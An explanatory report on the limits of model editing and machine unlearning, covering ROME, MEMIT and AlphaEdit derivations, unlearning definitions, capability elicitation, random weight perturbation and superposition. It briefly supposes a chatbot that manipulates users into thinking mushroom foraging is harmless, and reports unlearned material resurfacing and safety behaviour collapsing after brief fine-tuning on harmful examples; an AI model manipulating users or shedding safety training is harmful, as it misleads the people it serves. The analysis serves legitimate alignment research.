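# Limits of model editing and unlearning for correcting deployed AI models

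## What editing, unlearning and capability gains are

Model editing and machine unlearning change a trained AI model by altering its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Both target something narrow, such as a wrong fact, a piece of dangerous knowledge or a bad output habit. These repairs often pass their tests, but similar small changes meant to make a model more capable often fail. For example, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a tiny share of another model's weights. The second model's score on mathematics problems rose several-fold because that model stopped looping, or repeating the same lines without end. The same approach did almost nothing for a model that rarely looped.

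The two main possible explanations are that training has already made the improvements a small change could bring, or that different functions share so many weights that changing one usually affects others too.

### Weights, layers and training

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a long series of multiplications and additions, with its weights as the multipliers. Small models have hundreds of millions of weights, and large ones have many billions.

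In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the arithmetic runs through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Anyone who follows a single token through the stack therefore finds one running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer contributes. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the step that matters most for editing. Part of each layer ends in a weight matrix with columns $w_1, \dots, w_m$. The matrix receives a list of numbers called activations, $h_1, \dots, h_m$, one for each column, and the layer then adds this vector to the running total:

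$$h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \cdots + h_m w_m$$

The columns $w_j$ are fixed once training ends. The activations $h_j$ depend on the text and set how much of each column the layer adds. Changing column $w_j$ therefore changes the layer's output at every token where $h_j$ is not zero, even if that token is unrelated to the fault. Many of the edits researchers have tried are rank-one edits, which are changes to a weight matrix that respond to one input direction and change the output along one direction.

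Training sets the weights by gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. For a language model, the usual loss on one example is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives the correct continuation $y$ of the text $x$. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise with a small increase in each weight. The training program uses it to move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with new examples. Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, for a shorter time and on narrower data, such as examples of helpful answers.

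Strictly speaking, this procedure only lowers the error on a finite set of examples. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "learning" for lowering the expected error on the whole distribution the examples came from. The loss also measures only what the developer put into it. For example, next-token prediction on human writing does not directly measure whether a model's own long answers ever end.

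Networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function. For example, if someone swaps two neurons in a layer and makes the matching swap in the next layer, the network's outputs do not change. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as flat valleys in the space of weights, along which the loss stays level. A weight's position alone therefore doesn't show what it does, and an editor has to work that out for each network.

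### Model editing

Model editing means changing a trained model's weights to alter a chosen fact or behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, an introductory essay, describes the usual method, in which the editor writes a fact as subject, relation and object (the stock example is Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris) and replaces the object, say with Rome. Some methods find a layer that seems to hold the association and rewrite part of it by a fixed formula. Others train a second network to compute the weight change, or train the model to imitate a copy of itself that has the new fact in its prompt. Developers often group these methods with systems that leave the weights alone and keep corrections in a separate memory.

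*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) describes each edit more formally as an input $x$, the output $y$ that the model now prefers, and the output $a$ that it should prefer instead. Researchers then run three tests.

Reliability measures whether the edited model gives $a$ for $x$. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) counts an edit as successful if the desired name becomes the most probable continuation of a prompt such as "The president of the United States is". Generalisation measures whether the edit also succeeds on rewordings of the prompt, and locality measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

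In locality tests, "the same" means matching the original model's output token by token, whether or not that output is correct (*HoReN*, 2026). A model that gave the wrong source for the Danube before the edit, and gives the identical answer afterwards, gets full marks on that prompt. This is the right way to test whether an edit left everything else unchanged, but it covers only the unrelated prompts included in the test. *HoReN* also combines the three scores by their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, so that perfect reliability cannot make up for a locality score near zero.

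All three tests concern answers to prompts, but a developer may want to change more than any list of answers can cover. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* describes a hypothetical chatbot from which developers have edited out every fact about where poisonous mushrooms grow. If the chatbot tended to manipulate its users, the edits would not remove that tendency, and it could still persuade them that foraging is harmless.

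### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge or abilities. The forget set contains the examples that the method should remove, such as one patient's records or a collection of texts on making a pathogen. The retain set contains examples on which the model should stay the same. One simple method raises the loss on the forget set by running gradient descent in reverse, while training normally on the retain set to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities.

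The obvious alternative is to retrain from scratch without the data. If $D$ is the full training set and $F$ the forget set, a model trained on $D \setminus F$ (everything in $D$ except $F$) has never met $F$, so nothing of $F$ can remain. This costs about as much as the first training did. Unlearning starts from the finished model and tries to reach a similar result cheaply, which means that someone has to check how close it came. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make closeness to retraining the definition. Training involves chance, so both procedures yield a spread of possible models, and the two spreads must nearly coincide. A common criterion, taken from the theory of data privacy, requires for every set $S$ of possible models that

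$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged. $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, and small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that an observer could hardly tell which procedure had produced the model.

A model can meet this standard and still answer questions about the forget set correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a dataset with many circles and few stars, where the forget set is two circles and a star. A model retrained without the forget set gets the star wrong but still classifies the two circles correctly, because it learned enough from the remaining circles. This outcome is fine for a privacy request, since the person's data no longer has any effect. It is close to useless for removing a dangerous skill, because a developer who removes a sample of the relevant documents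 leaves a model that learned the same skill from the others.

Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call the removal of specific examples "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole behaviour, judged against a model retrained without any example of that behaviour, whether or not the example was listed for removal. Yoon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but use "unlearning" only for the deletion of specified data. They call the other goals suppression, obfuscation, editing or refusal. Researchers working on language models mostly use "unlearning" for all of these.

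The dispute over terms reflects a practical difference between a model that no longer has some knowledge and one that no longer shows it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which targets the influence of data on the weights, from suppression, which targets the outputs, and warns that people treat the two as interchangeable. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question in the forget set gets a perfect score if the only test is whether it fails those questions. Yoon and colleagues cite cases in which supposedly forgotten material came back after a paraphrase, a little further training, or a routine compression of the weights to lower precision.

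### Repairs, released abilities and capability gains

People use "improvement" for different kinds of change. One kind is a repair, which corrects a specified fault, fact or behaviour. An example is a weight change that makes a city's information chatbot give the library's new opening hours instead of the old ones. The three editing tests are the natural way to measure a repair, because the developer can say in advance which answers should change.

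A capability gain is an improvement on tasks that the model could not do before under any ordinary prompt or setting. For example, if an app cannot read Arabic handwriting, however the user phrases the request, and training on thousands of labelled pages gives it that skill, the improvement is a capability gain. Other weight changes raise a model's score by making it use an ability it already had. A homework helper might get long division wrong when a pupil asks for only the answer, but right when the pupil asks for the steps. A weight change that makes it write out the steps unasked will raise its score, perhaps by a lot, without being a capability gain.

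According to *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes in wording. The capability is latent if prompting or steering (pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) can bring it out, and absent if only training can supply it. The first test is therefore to try the unchanged model with many prompts and settings. One success shows that the ability was already there, but repeated failure doesn't prove it absent, because someone may still find a better prompt.

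Test scores before the change will not decide the matter either, since, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe, a latent ability and a missing one can start from the same score. Their proposal is to measure how much information the model has to absorb before it performs well. As training proceeds through $n$ examples, they add up how far the loss on each new example exceeds the loss that the finished model reaches on fresh data:

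$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ are the weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ are the final weights. Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and their loss falls from 2.0 to 0.2. The first model's loss stays at 2.0 for five examples and then drops to 0.2, so its total excess over the final loss is 5 × 1.8 = 9. The second model's loss falls evenly over the whole run, so its average excess is 0.9 and its total is about 900. The second model took in about 100 times as much information, even though both models have the same scores before and after training.

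In experiments reported in *Bits That Count*, bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to comparable performance, sometimes no more than a single example contains. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A hundred parameters seem too few to hold a new skill, so most of that difference was probably access to skills already present. One difficulty with the measure is that loss also drops quickly early in training when a model is merely learning the expected answer format, which Donoway and colleagues treat as separate from acquiring a capability.

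A single edit can also fit more than one category. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, interprets the looping case as the removal of an obstacle, with no mathematical ability added, and Takehi and colleagues agree. The edit was a repair that raised the score by letting the model use an ability it already had. The score alone could not have shown this, and the better evidence is that the model that rarely looped barely improved.

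### Two explanations

According to the optimisation explanation, training leaves few small changes that would make the model more capable, because gradient descent has already made an enormous number of small changes to lower the loss. A repair can still succeed because it usually targets something that the loss did not measure or that changed after training.

The entanglement explanation is that the same weights serve many functions, so a change aimed at one function disturbs others. A piece of knowledge may also depend on so many weights that a local change does not fully replace or remove it. If this is right, local changes should work where the target is separable from the rest, and do harm or fail to last where it is not.

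A model could be at a point where no small change would improve it overall and also have thoroughly entangled functions. But entanglement affects repairs too, so if it is severe, many repairs should be failing, perhaps in ways the usual tests do not detect.

The claim that repairs succeed therefore needs testing, and there is reason to doubt it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) scored the same single edits twice, once by the field's usual procedure and once under conditions closer to real use. On one question-answering dataset and one chat model, the reliability of ROME, a method that makes rank-one edits, fell from 0.96 to 0.74. The reliability of MEND, which trains a second network to compute the edit, fell from 0.97 to 0.29. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) finds that standard tests contain no negative examples and that edits that pass them often rely on shortcuts. For instance,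 an edited model might produce "Rome" whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up, even when the question calls for a denial.

The two kinds of change are also tested differently. An edit can count as successful if the model gives one chosen answer to a prompt and its rewordings, whereas a capability gain has to show up on a held-out test, which often has hundreds of questions, none of them used in designing or choosing the change. This difference in testing, rather than either explanation, may account for some of the contrast between easy repairs and elusive gains.

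## What theory predicts for a model that is already optimised

If training has brought a model's loss to a local minimum, no small change to the weights can lower it, however well chosen. A small change can still reach different weights with the same loss, which is enough for many repairs.

### The loss around trained weights

After a small change $\delta$ to the trained weights $\theta$, the loss is approximately

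$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

Here $L(\theta)$ is the loss before the change. The gradient $g$ lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and $g^\top\delta$ is the sum of each slope times the change in that weight. The Hessian $H$ is a square table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the weights move, and $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$ is the effect of this curvature on the loss. At a minimum, every slope is zero and the surface does not curve downward in any direction, so the gradient term vanishes and the curvature term cannot lower the loss. The approximation holds only for small changes, so it does not rule out a larger change that reaches a lower minimum.

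A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows why a repair can still be cheap. Suppose its training loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(100x^2 + 0.01y^2\right)$$

and training has finished at $(0,0)$, where both slopes are zero. Moving $x$ by 1 raises the loss by 50. Moving $y$ by 1 raises it by 0.005, a ten-thousandth as much. The $x$ direction is steep and the $y$ direction is flat.

Now a developer wants a repair that training never rewarded, and measures it with a second loss, $R = (y-1)^2$. Moving $y$ to 1 reduces $R$ from 1 to 0 and raises the original loss by only 0.005. If the repair required moving $x$ by 1 instead, the original loss would rise by 50. If changing either weight would work, so that $R = (x+y-1)^2$, the developer can make almost the whole change through $y$, which again raises the original loss by about 0.005.

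### Flat and steep directions in real models

Real models have far more flat directions than steep ones, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights. In GPT-2-Medium, a 2019 language model with roughly 355 million weights, *Towards Efficient LLMs Annealing with Principled Sample Selection* (2026) finds that 34 directions hold 94.5% of the Hessian's spectral energy, a measure of total curvature. On average, a step in a random direction would have only about a ten-millionth of its squared length in those 34 directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theorem that, for an update in a random direction, the expected damage depends on the average curvature, and a large overlap with any small set of sensitive directions is exponentially unlikely.

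Tests with random changes are consistent with this prediction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of several models in random directions and scored them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores hardly changed up to a certain distance, then collapsed beyond it. At the noise level they chose, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions did not harm Qwen2.5-7B's safety score. But a short move in the worst direction they found degraded every ability they tested.

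Editors choose a repair because it changes behaviour, so it is more likely than a random step to point in a sensitive direction. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ten steps of training on harmful examples broke a model's safety behaviour, although its mathematics and coding scores held up. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also reports that real fine-tuning paths systematically violate the theorem's reassuring prediction. The two-weight example shows that a repair can do little damage, but an editor still has to find a repair that stays in the flat directions.

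A model also relies on the flat directions in its weights. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an edit that keeps the steep part of a model's weights and discards the flat part. The edited models recited much less memorised text, but they also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a source to read. Logical reasoning mostly survived. This makes sense if a single fact matters in very few training examples, because losing it would then barely change the average loss and its direction would look flat. An edit can therefore have little effect on the training loss and still remove something a user needs.

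These curvature measurements may also be inaccurate, because the edit relies on K-FAC, an approximation that treats each layer's curvature separately. A direction that looks flat within one layer may not be flat for the whole network. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) used the full Hessian in models of up to 100 billion weights and found that layer-by-layer approximations can have errors as large as the quantity they estimate.

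### How much information a change has to supply

A second argument for expecting repairs to be easier than capability gains doesn't depend on the shape of the loss. Someone who corrects a fact already knows the right output, and picking out one correct token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most $\log_2 50{,}000$, or about 16 bits. Adding a skill requires a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. An arbitrary table that assigns each of 1,000 words one of 1,000 answers takes $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10,000 bits, and nobody can write the change without the table. Training gets this information from data, one example at a time.

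Most skills are less arbitrary than that. A page of text can describe long division completely, but it is harder to express the procedure in the weights of a particular network, where the same function can take many forms. People who discuss self-improving AI disagree about whether a machine could learn to do this directly. Optimists point out that programs can predict how a protein folds without simulating all the physics. They argue that a model might similarly learn to predict what a weight change will do, then write a reasoning circuit straight into a network.

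Sceptics reply that the right change depends on how the network errs on real inputs. Finding those errors requires running the inputs and comparing the outputs with a target, which is most of the work of computing a gradient. The protein comparison also supports their view, because the folding programs learned from a large collection of solved structures. A weight-editing program would presumably need its own large collection of edits with measured effects. Even then, it would be worth using only if it took fewer resources than fine-tuning.

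Removing the parts of a model that cause errors can improve it only so far. In a model trained to predict the moves of human chess players, switching off the few neurons most associated with bad moves might bring its play near the 90th percentile of the players in its data. It is very unlikely to bring the model anywhere near Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. Each removal after the first few should have less effect, and deletion cannot add chess knowledge that the network never had.

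Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested how much ordinary fine-tuning adds to the abilities a model already has in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned 18 language models on 17 tasks with LoRA, a common method that adds a small low-rank change to each weight matrix. For comparison, they trained only one fixed vector per layer and added it to the residual stream. Each vector is the same for every input, so the unchanged model must compute any differences between answers. Mean accuracy rose from 0.620 to 0.746 with the fixed vectors and to 0.745 with LoRA, which suggests that fine-tuning on these tasks mostly released abilities the models already had.

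They also included a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, whose rules a model can learn only from the fine-tuning data. When they reduced each trained LoRA to the part that is the same for every input, that part kept 92% of the gain on simple operations such as copying the input, but 74% on the cipher and the table. The information argument might suggest a larger gap. One reason it is small is that a fixed vector can store a small table. Vectors trained directly on the cipher and the table did as well as LoRA, because the model could already look up entries and the data only had to supply them.

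### Why a trained model may still have room to improve

Developers rarely train a large model all the way to a minimum. Each training step estimates the gradient from a batch of examples, and the error in that estimate perturbs the weights. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) find in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* that this noise largely determines where the weights settle late in pretraining. Small batches leave the model in a wider valley of the loss landscape, while large batches take it to a deeper one. In their theory, enlarging the batch and shrinking the step size reduce the noise in similar ways. The final loss therefore depends partly on the training settings, and a developer can lower it further by continuing to train with less noise.

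Plain gradient descent is also slowest along the flat directions. Zhou and colleagues show that it is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which is 0.02 in the two-weight example. If $y$ starts at 1, each step then shrinks it by at most 0.02%, so halving it takes at least about 3,500 steps. Optimisers that rescale the step for each weight speed this up. But training can lower the loss by only another 0.005, so a developer watching the loss would see little reason to continue, even if some task depended heavily on $y$.

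Even a model at a minimum of the training loss would not be at its best on every task. The training loss is an average, and its slope can be zero because the slopes of different tasks cancel. Suppose one task has loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-1)^2$ and another $\tfrac{1}{2}(y+1)^2$. The average is lowest at $y=0$, where each task has a loss of 0.5. Moving to $y=1$ reduces the first task's loss to 0 and raises the second's to 2, and moving to $y=-1$ does the reverse. No small change from $y=0$ improves the average, but there are models nearby that do one of the tasks perfectly.

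Test scores also behave differently from the loss because each question is usually marked right or wrong. Chen and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to the correct text varies smoothly as the weights change, while scores on generated answers stay level and then drop. A correct answer that is just short of being the model's first choice earns no credit, so a small change that makes it the first choice can add a whole point while hardly affecting the loss.

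### Random changes to trained weights

If trained weights were at a minimum for every task, random changes would not help on any of them. Gan and Isola (2026) tested this in *Neural Thickets* by making 500 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models, adding a small random number to every weight. Between the 0.5-billion-weight model and the 32-billion-weight model, the share of copies that matched or beat the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Copies that improved on one task tended to get worse on others, as in the example with two tasks.

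The larger shares are less striking than they look, because they include ties and because roughly half the copies would match or beat the original by luck if noise changed which questions a model got right without changing its underlying accuracy. The figures do clearly show that large models tolerate noise much better than small ones.

Gan and Isola turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote of their answers. RandOpt was competitive with standard reinforcement-learning methods. On GSM8K, however, 19.0 percentage points of its gain for a 3-billion-weight model came from putting correct answers in the form the checker accepted, and 12.3 came from problems the original model had got wrong.

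In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then got nearly the same ones without changing the weights. They gave each copy a fixed random bias on its output scores, so that it favoured some tokens and avoided others throughout, and kept the same selection and voting. With equal numbers of copies, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on Countdown, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 91.8% with noisy weights and to 91.6% with biased output scores. Sampling 50 ordinary answers from the original model and voting, without selection, gave 92.0%. Selection mattered more for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too unreliable for a vote.

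The optimisation explanation concerns one changed model, which a vote of 50 cannot test. Dufour and colleagues found that the best single noisy copy gained 11 points on the examples they had used to choose it, but only 2.4 on held-out ones. Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, searched for a good single model more efficiently, using the results so far to decide which weight change to try next. They report these average accuracies for Qwen2.5-Instruct models:

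| Task and model size | Selection examples, before → after (%) | Held-out test, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 0.5B | 4.5 → 17.1 | 0.4 → 9.3 |
| Countdown, 1.5B | 10.7 → 26.3 | 12.2 → 15.1 |
| Countdown, 3B | 12.5 → 32.3 | 15.5 → 19.7 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 57.1 → 62.2 | 43.8 → 43.9 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 72.0 → 84.5 | 61.5 → 67.8 |
| MATH-500, 0.5B | 37.0 → 44.6 | 30.7 → 28.6 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 58.0 → 63.8 | 41.0 → 40.4 |

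Every score rose on the selection examples. On held-out questions, the search produced mostly modest gains on Countdown and, for the larger model, on GSM8K, but none on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. One run on the 3-billion-weight model reached 34.5% on Countdown, but Cendra and colleagues could not find that region again. Much better single models may exist nearby but be hard to find. Gan and Isola offer some support for this. When they trained one 1.5-billion-weight model on answers from its 50 best copies, its GSM8K score rose from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the vote achieved. But they used gradient training on worked answers, which supply far more information than a random search gets from its scores.

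The random search probably succeeds by releasing abilities the model already has. Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language or format. For each behaviour, they had already measured how far they could rescale or rotate a trained fixed vector before it stopped working. Random noise never produced an improved model where that range was narrowest, but it did for 17% of the combinations of model and behaviour where the range was widest. On this account, a successful perturbation changes the model in roughly the same way as a trained vector would.

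### Where gains should still be possible

The optimisation explanation allows small changes to help in two situations. One is when the target differs from what training rewarded, such as an accepted answer format or one task at the expense of others. Liu's *When does RandOpt work?* illustrates this with a toy experiment. Liu trained a small network to continue a sine wave one step at a time, then adapted it to produce whole stretches of various lengths. On the shortest stretch, the weights were already close to the best ones, and gradient training easily beat random search. On a stretch five times as long, random search reduced the error to 0.081, compared with 0.234 for gradient training. The results varied with the random seed, so they are only suggestive.

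In the other situation, training stopped early. Further training should then be the natural way to get the gain, because the gradient still points towards it, but it may take a lot of data. Gröger and colleagues followed OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. After 9 billion training tokens, fixed vectors raised its accuracy on text classification from 0.57 to 0.86. On science questions, adaptation did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had trained on 105 billion tokens.

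Outside these situations, a small edit should not improve held-out performance, and the more thoroughly training has optimised a target, the less an edit should improve it. Evidence against the explanation would include a small edit, written without training data, that broadly improved something training had directly rewarded, or frequent failures of repairs that do not conflict with the training objective. The loss expansion does not explain why correcting one fact should disturb another, unless the two depend on the same weights.

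## What theory predicts when weights are shared between functions

An editor can change one fact without affecting another if the two use separate parts of a layer. If those parts overlap, changing one fact also shifts the other, and a short formula gives the size of the shift for the simplest edits.

### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". In the usual account, each feature has its own direction in a layer's activations, and the network adds that direction in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. With feature strengths $f_1, \dots, f_d$ and directions $a_1, \dots, a_d$, the layer holds the vector

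$$z = f_1 a_1 + f_2 a_2 + \cdots + f_d a_d$$

A vector with $m$ entries has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The result is interference, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out as an equation. If every direction has length 1 and a later layer reads feature $i$ by measuring how far $z$ points along $a_i$, it gets

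$$a_i^\top z = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (a_i^\top a_j)\, f_j$$

The sum is the interference. It contains every other feature that is present in the same input, multiplied by its overlap with feature $i$.

A network can often tolerate overlap between features. Suppose it stores three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −0.5. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, giving the correct readings of 1, 0 and 0. This fails when all three features are equally strong, because their directions cancel and leave the same vector as an input with none of them. Superposition therefore causes little error if the features rarely occur together.

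No arrangement of the directions can avoid overlap altogether. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of $d(d-m)/m$ for the sum of squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of $d$ features in $m$ dimensions. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and ten times as many features, the bound averages 9 per feature, which is an overlap of about 0.015 with each of the other 40,959 features if spread evenly. Nobody knows the true number of features in a large language model, since researchers have to estimate the features and their directions from its activations.

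Two features can also share neurons when their directions are perpendicular and so don't overlap. If the directions lie at 45° to the neuron axes, every neuron responds to both features. Switching off a neuron then disturbs both, but an edit along one direction can leave the other feature unchanged. For rank-one edits, the overlap between directions therefore matters more than how many functions use a given weight.

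### How ROME changes a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, recalls facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model often failed to give the right answer. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its value from the run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which ends in the kind of weight matrix that editing methods usually change.

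ROME treats that matrix, $W$, as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the list of activations that enters the matrix, and the value is the output $Wk$. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the model knows about it. Let the columns of $K$ be many such keys and the columns of $V$ their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made $W$ the best fit to all these pairs, in the sense that it minimises the squared error $\lVert WK - V\rVert^2$. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

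$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

Changing a fact requires a key and a new value. ROME computes the key $k$ by averaging the subject's key over 50 short random texts placed before the name. It finds the new value $v^*$ by gradient descent on the layer's output, with the weights held fixed. The objective is to make the new answer probable while keeping the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to what it was.

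The new matrix $\hat W$ has to satisfy $\hat W k = v^*$ exactly and fit the old pairs as well as it can under that constraint. The standard way to solve such a problem is to add an unknown vector $\Lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, for the constraint:

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k^\top$$

Write $C$ for $KK^\top$ and $\Delta W$ for $\hat W - W$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $\Delta W\, C = \Lambda k^\top$, so $\Delta W = \Lambda (C^{-1}k)^\top$. The constraint also requires $\Delta W k = v^* - Wk$, which fixes $\Lambda$. The result is the ROME update:

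$$\Delta W = \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The factor $v^* - Wk$ is the change that the editor wants in the output. The rest of the formula determines how much of that change each input receives. For any other key $k'$,

$$\Delta W k' = s\,(v^* - Wk), \qquad s = \frac{k'^\top C^{-1} k}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

The edited key has $s = 1$ and receives the whole change. Another key is unaffected only if its $s$ is zero.

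In the simplest case, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k = (1, 0)$. For a second key $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$, $s$ is 0.6, so an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris also shifts the second subject's output towards Paris by 60% of the intended amount. A perpendicular key, such as $(0, 1)$, has $s = 0$, so its output does not shift. Whether the 60% shift changes the second subject's answer depends on the later layers.

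The matrix $C$ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. ROME estimates it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, according to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), and uses it to keep an edit from overwriting unrelated knowledge. Suppose ordinary text uses the first coordinate much more than the second, so that $C$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the editor changes the key $(1, 1)$. The common key $(1, 0)$ receives about 1% of the change and the rare key $(0, 1)$ receives about 99%, whereas each would receive 50% if $C$ were the identity matrix. So $C$ shifts the interference from common inputs to rare ones. This keeps the average error low, but it can increase the error on an obscure fact, which has little effect on the average.

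### Many edits to the same layer

Each edit leaves its own error behind. If edit $i$ makes an output change $r_i$ and a fraction $s_i$ of it reaches some unrelated key, the total shift at that key after $n$ edits is

$$s_1 r_1 + s_2 r_2 + \cdots + s_n r_n$$

Suppose every $s_i$ is 0.05 and every $r_i$ has length 1. If the changes point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of $n$, reaching about 0.5 after 100 edits. If they all point the same way, the total grows in proportion to $n$ and reaches 5, five times the size of a deliberate edit. Later edits also disturb earlier ones, because they change the output for an edited fact's key just as they do for any other key.

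*Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends ROME's formula to a long series of edits in this way and finds that the accumulated term vanishes only when the representations of different facts are perpendicular. The cancelling case may also be too optimistic. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, early edits changed varied sets of weights, but later ones kept changing the same small set, mostly in the same direction, and gradually overwrote the earlier edits.

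*BetaEdit* (2026) shows how much the choice of key can matter. Editing methods usually take the key from the last token of the subject's name, which differs from one fact to the next. With keys chosen this way, Llama 3 could absorb 10,000 edits. When the keys came from the last token of the prompt instead, often a word such as "is", many of them were similar. After 300 edits, only 54.7% worked, and by 2,000 the model was effectively ruined. Overlapping keys are the most likely cause, although the end of the prompt may also be a worse place to edit a fact.

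Meng and others later designed MEMIT to make many edits at once. It gives up the demand that each new fact fit exactly. In the notation of Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, it chooses the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ are those of the knowledge to preserve, which in practice comes from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The two terms compete, so MEMIT has to accept some error on the old knowledge in order to install the new.

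AlphaEdit is designed to end this competition by allowing only changes $\Delta$ that have no effect on the preserved keys $K_0$, so that $\Delta K_0 = 0$. It multiplies the change by a projection matrix $P$, which removes every input direction that the preserved keys use and leaves only the remaining directions, called the null space. It also penalises large changes and changes that would affect earlier edits.

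In the two-dimensional example, the projection protects the listed key but makes the edit larger and moves its side effect to an unlisted key. Suppose the editor again changes $k = (1, 0)$ and now protects $k' = (0.6, 0.8)$. The edit may respond only to the direction perpendicular to $k'$. To give $k$ the whole change, it must multiply the first coordinate by 1 and the second by −0.75, then add the results. The protected key therefore receives $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$, but $(0, 1)$, which the plain edit left alone, now receives −0.75 of the change.

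A real layer has thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 preserved keys use nearly all of them, which leaves little room for the edit. Fang and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$, which measure how much the preserved keys use each direction, are rarely exactly zero, so they treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. *EvoEdit* (2025) proves that, for a key of length 1, the resulting leak is at most the size of the edit times the error in the projection. That error cannot be zero when the projection comes from a finite sample of keys, and the leak builds up over successive edits, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out.

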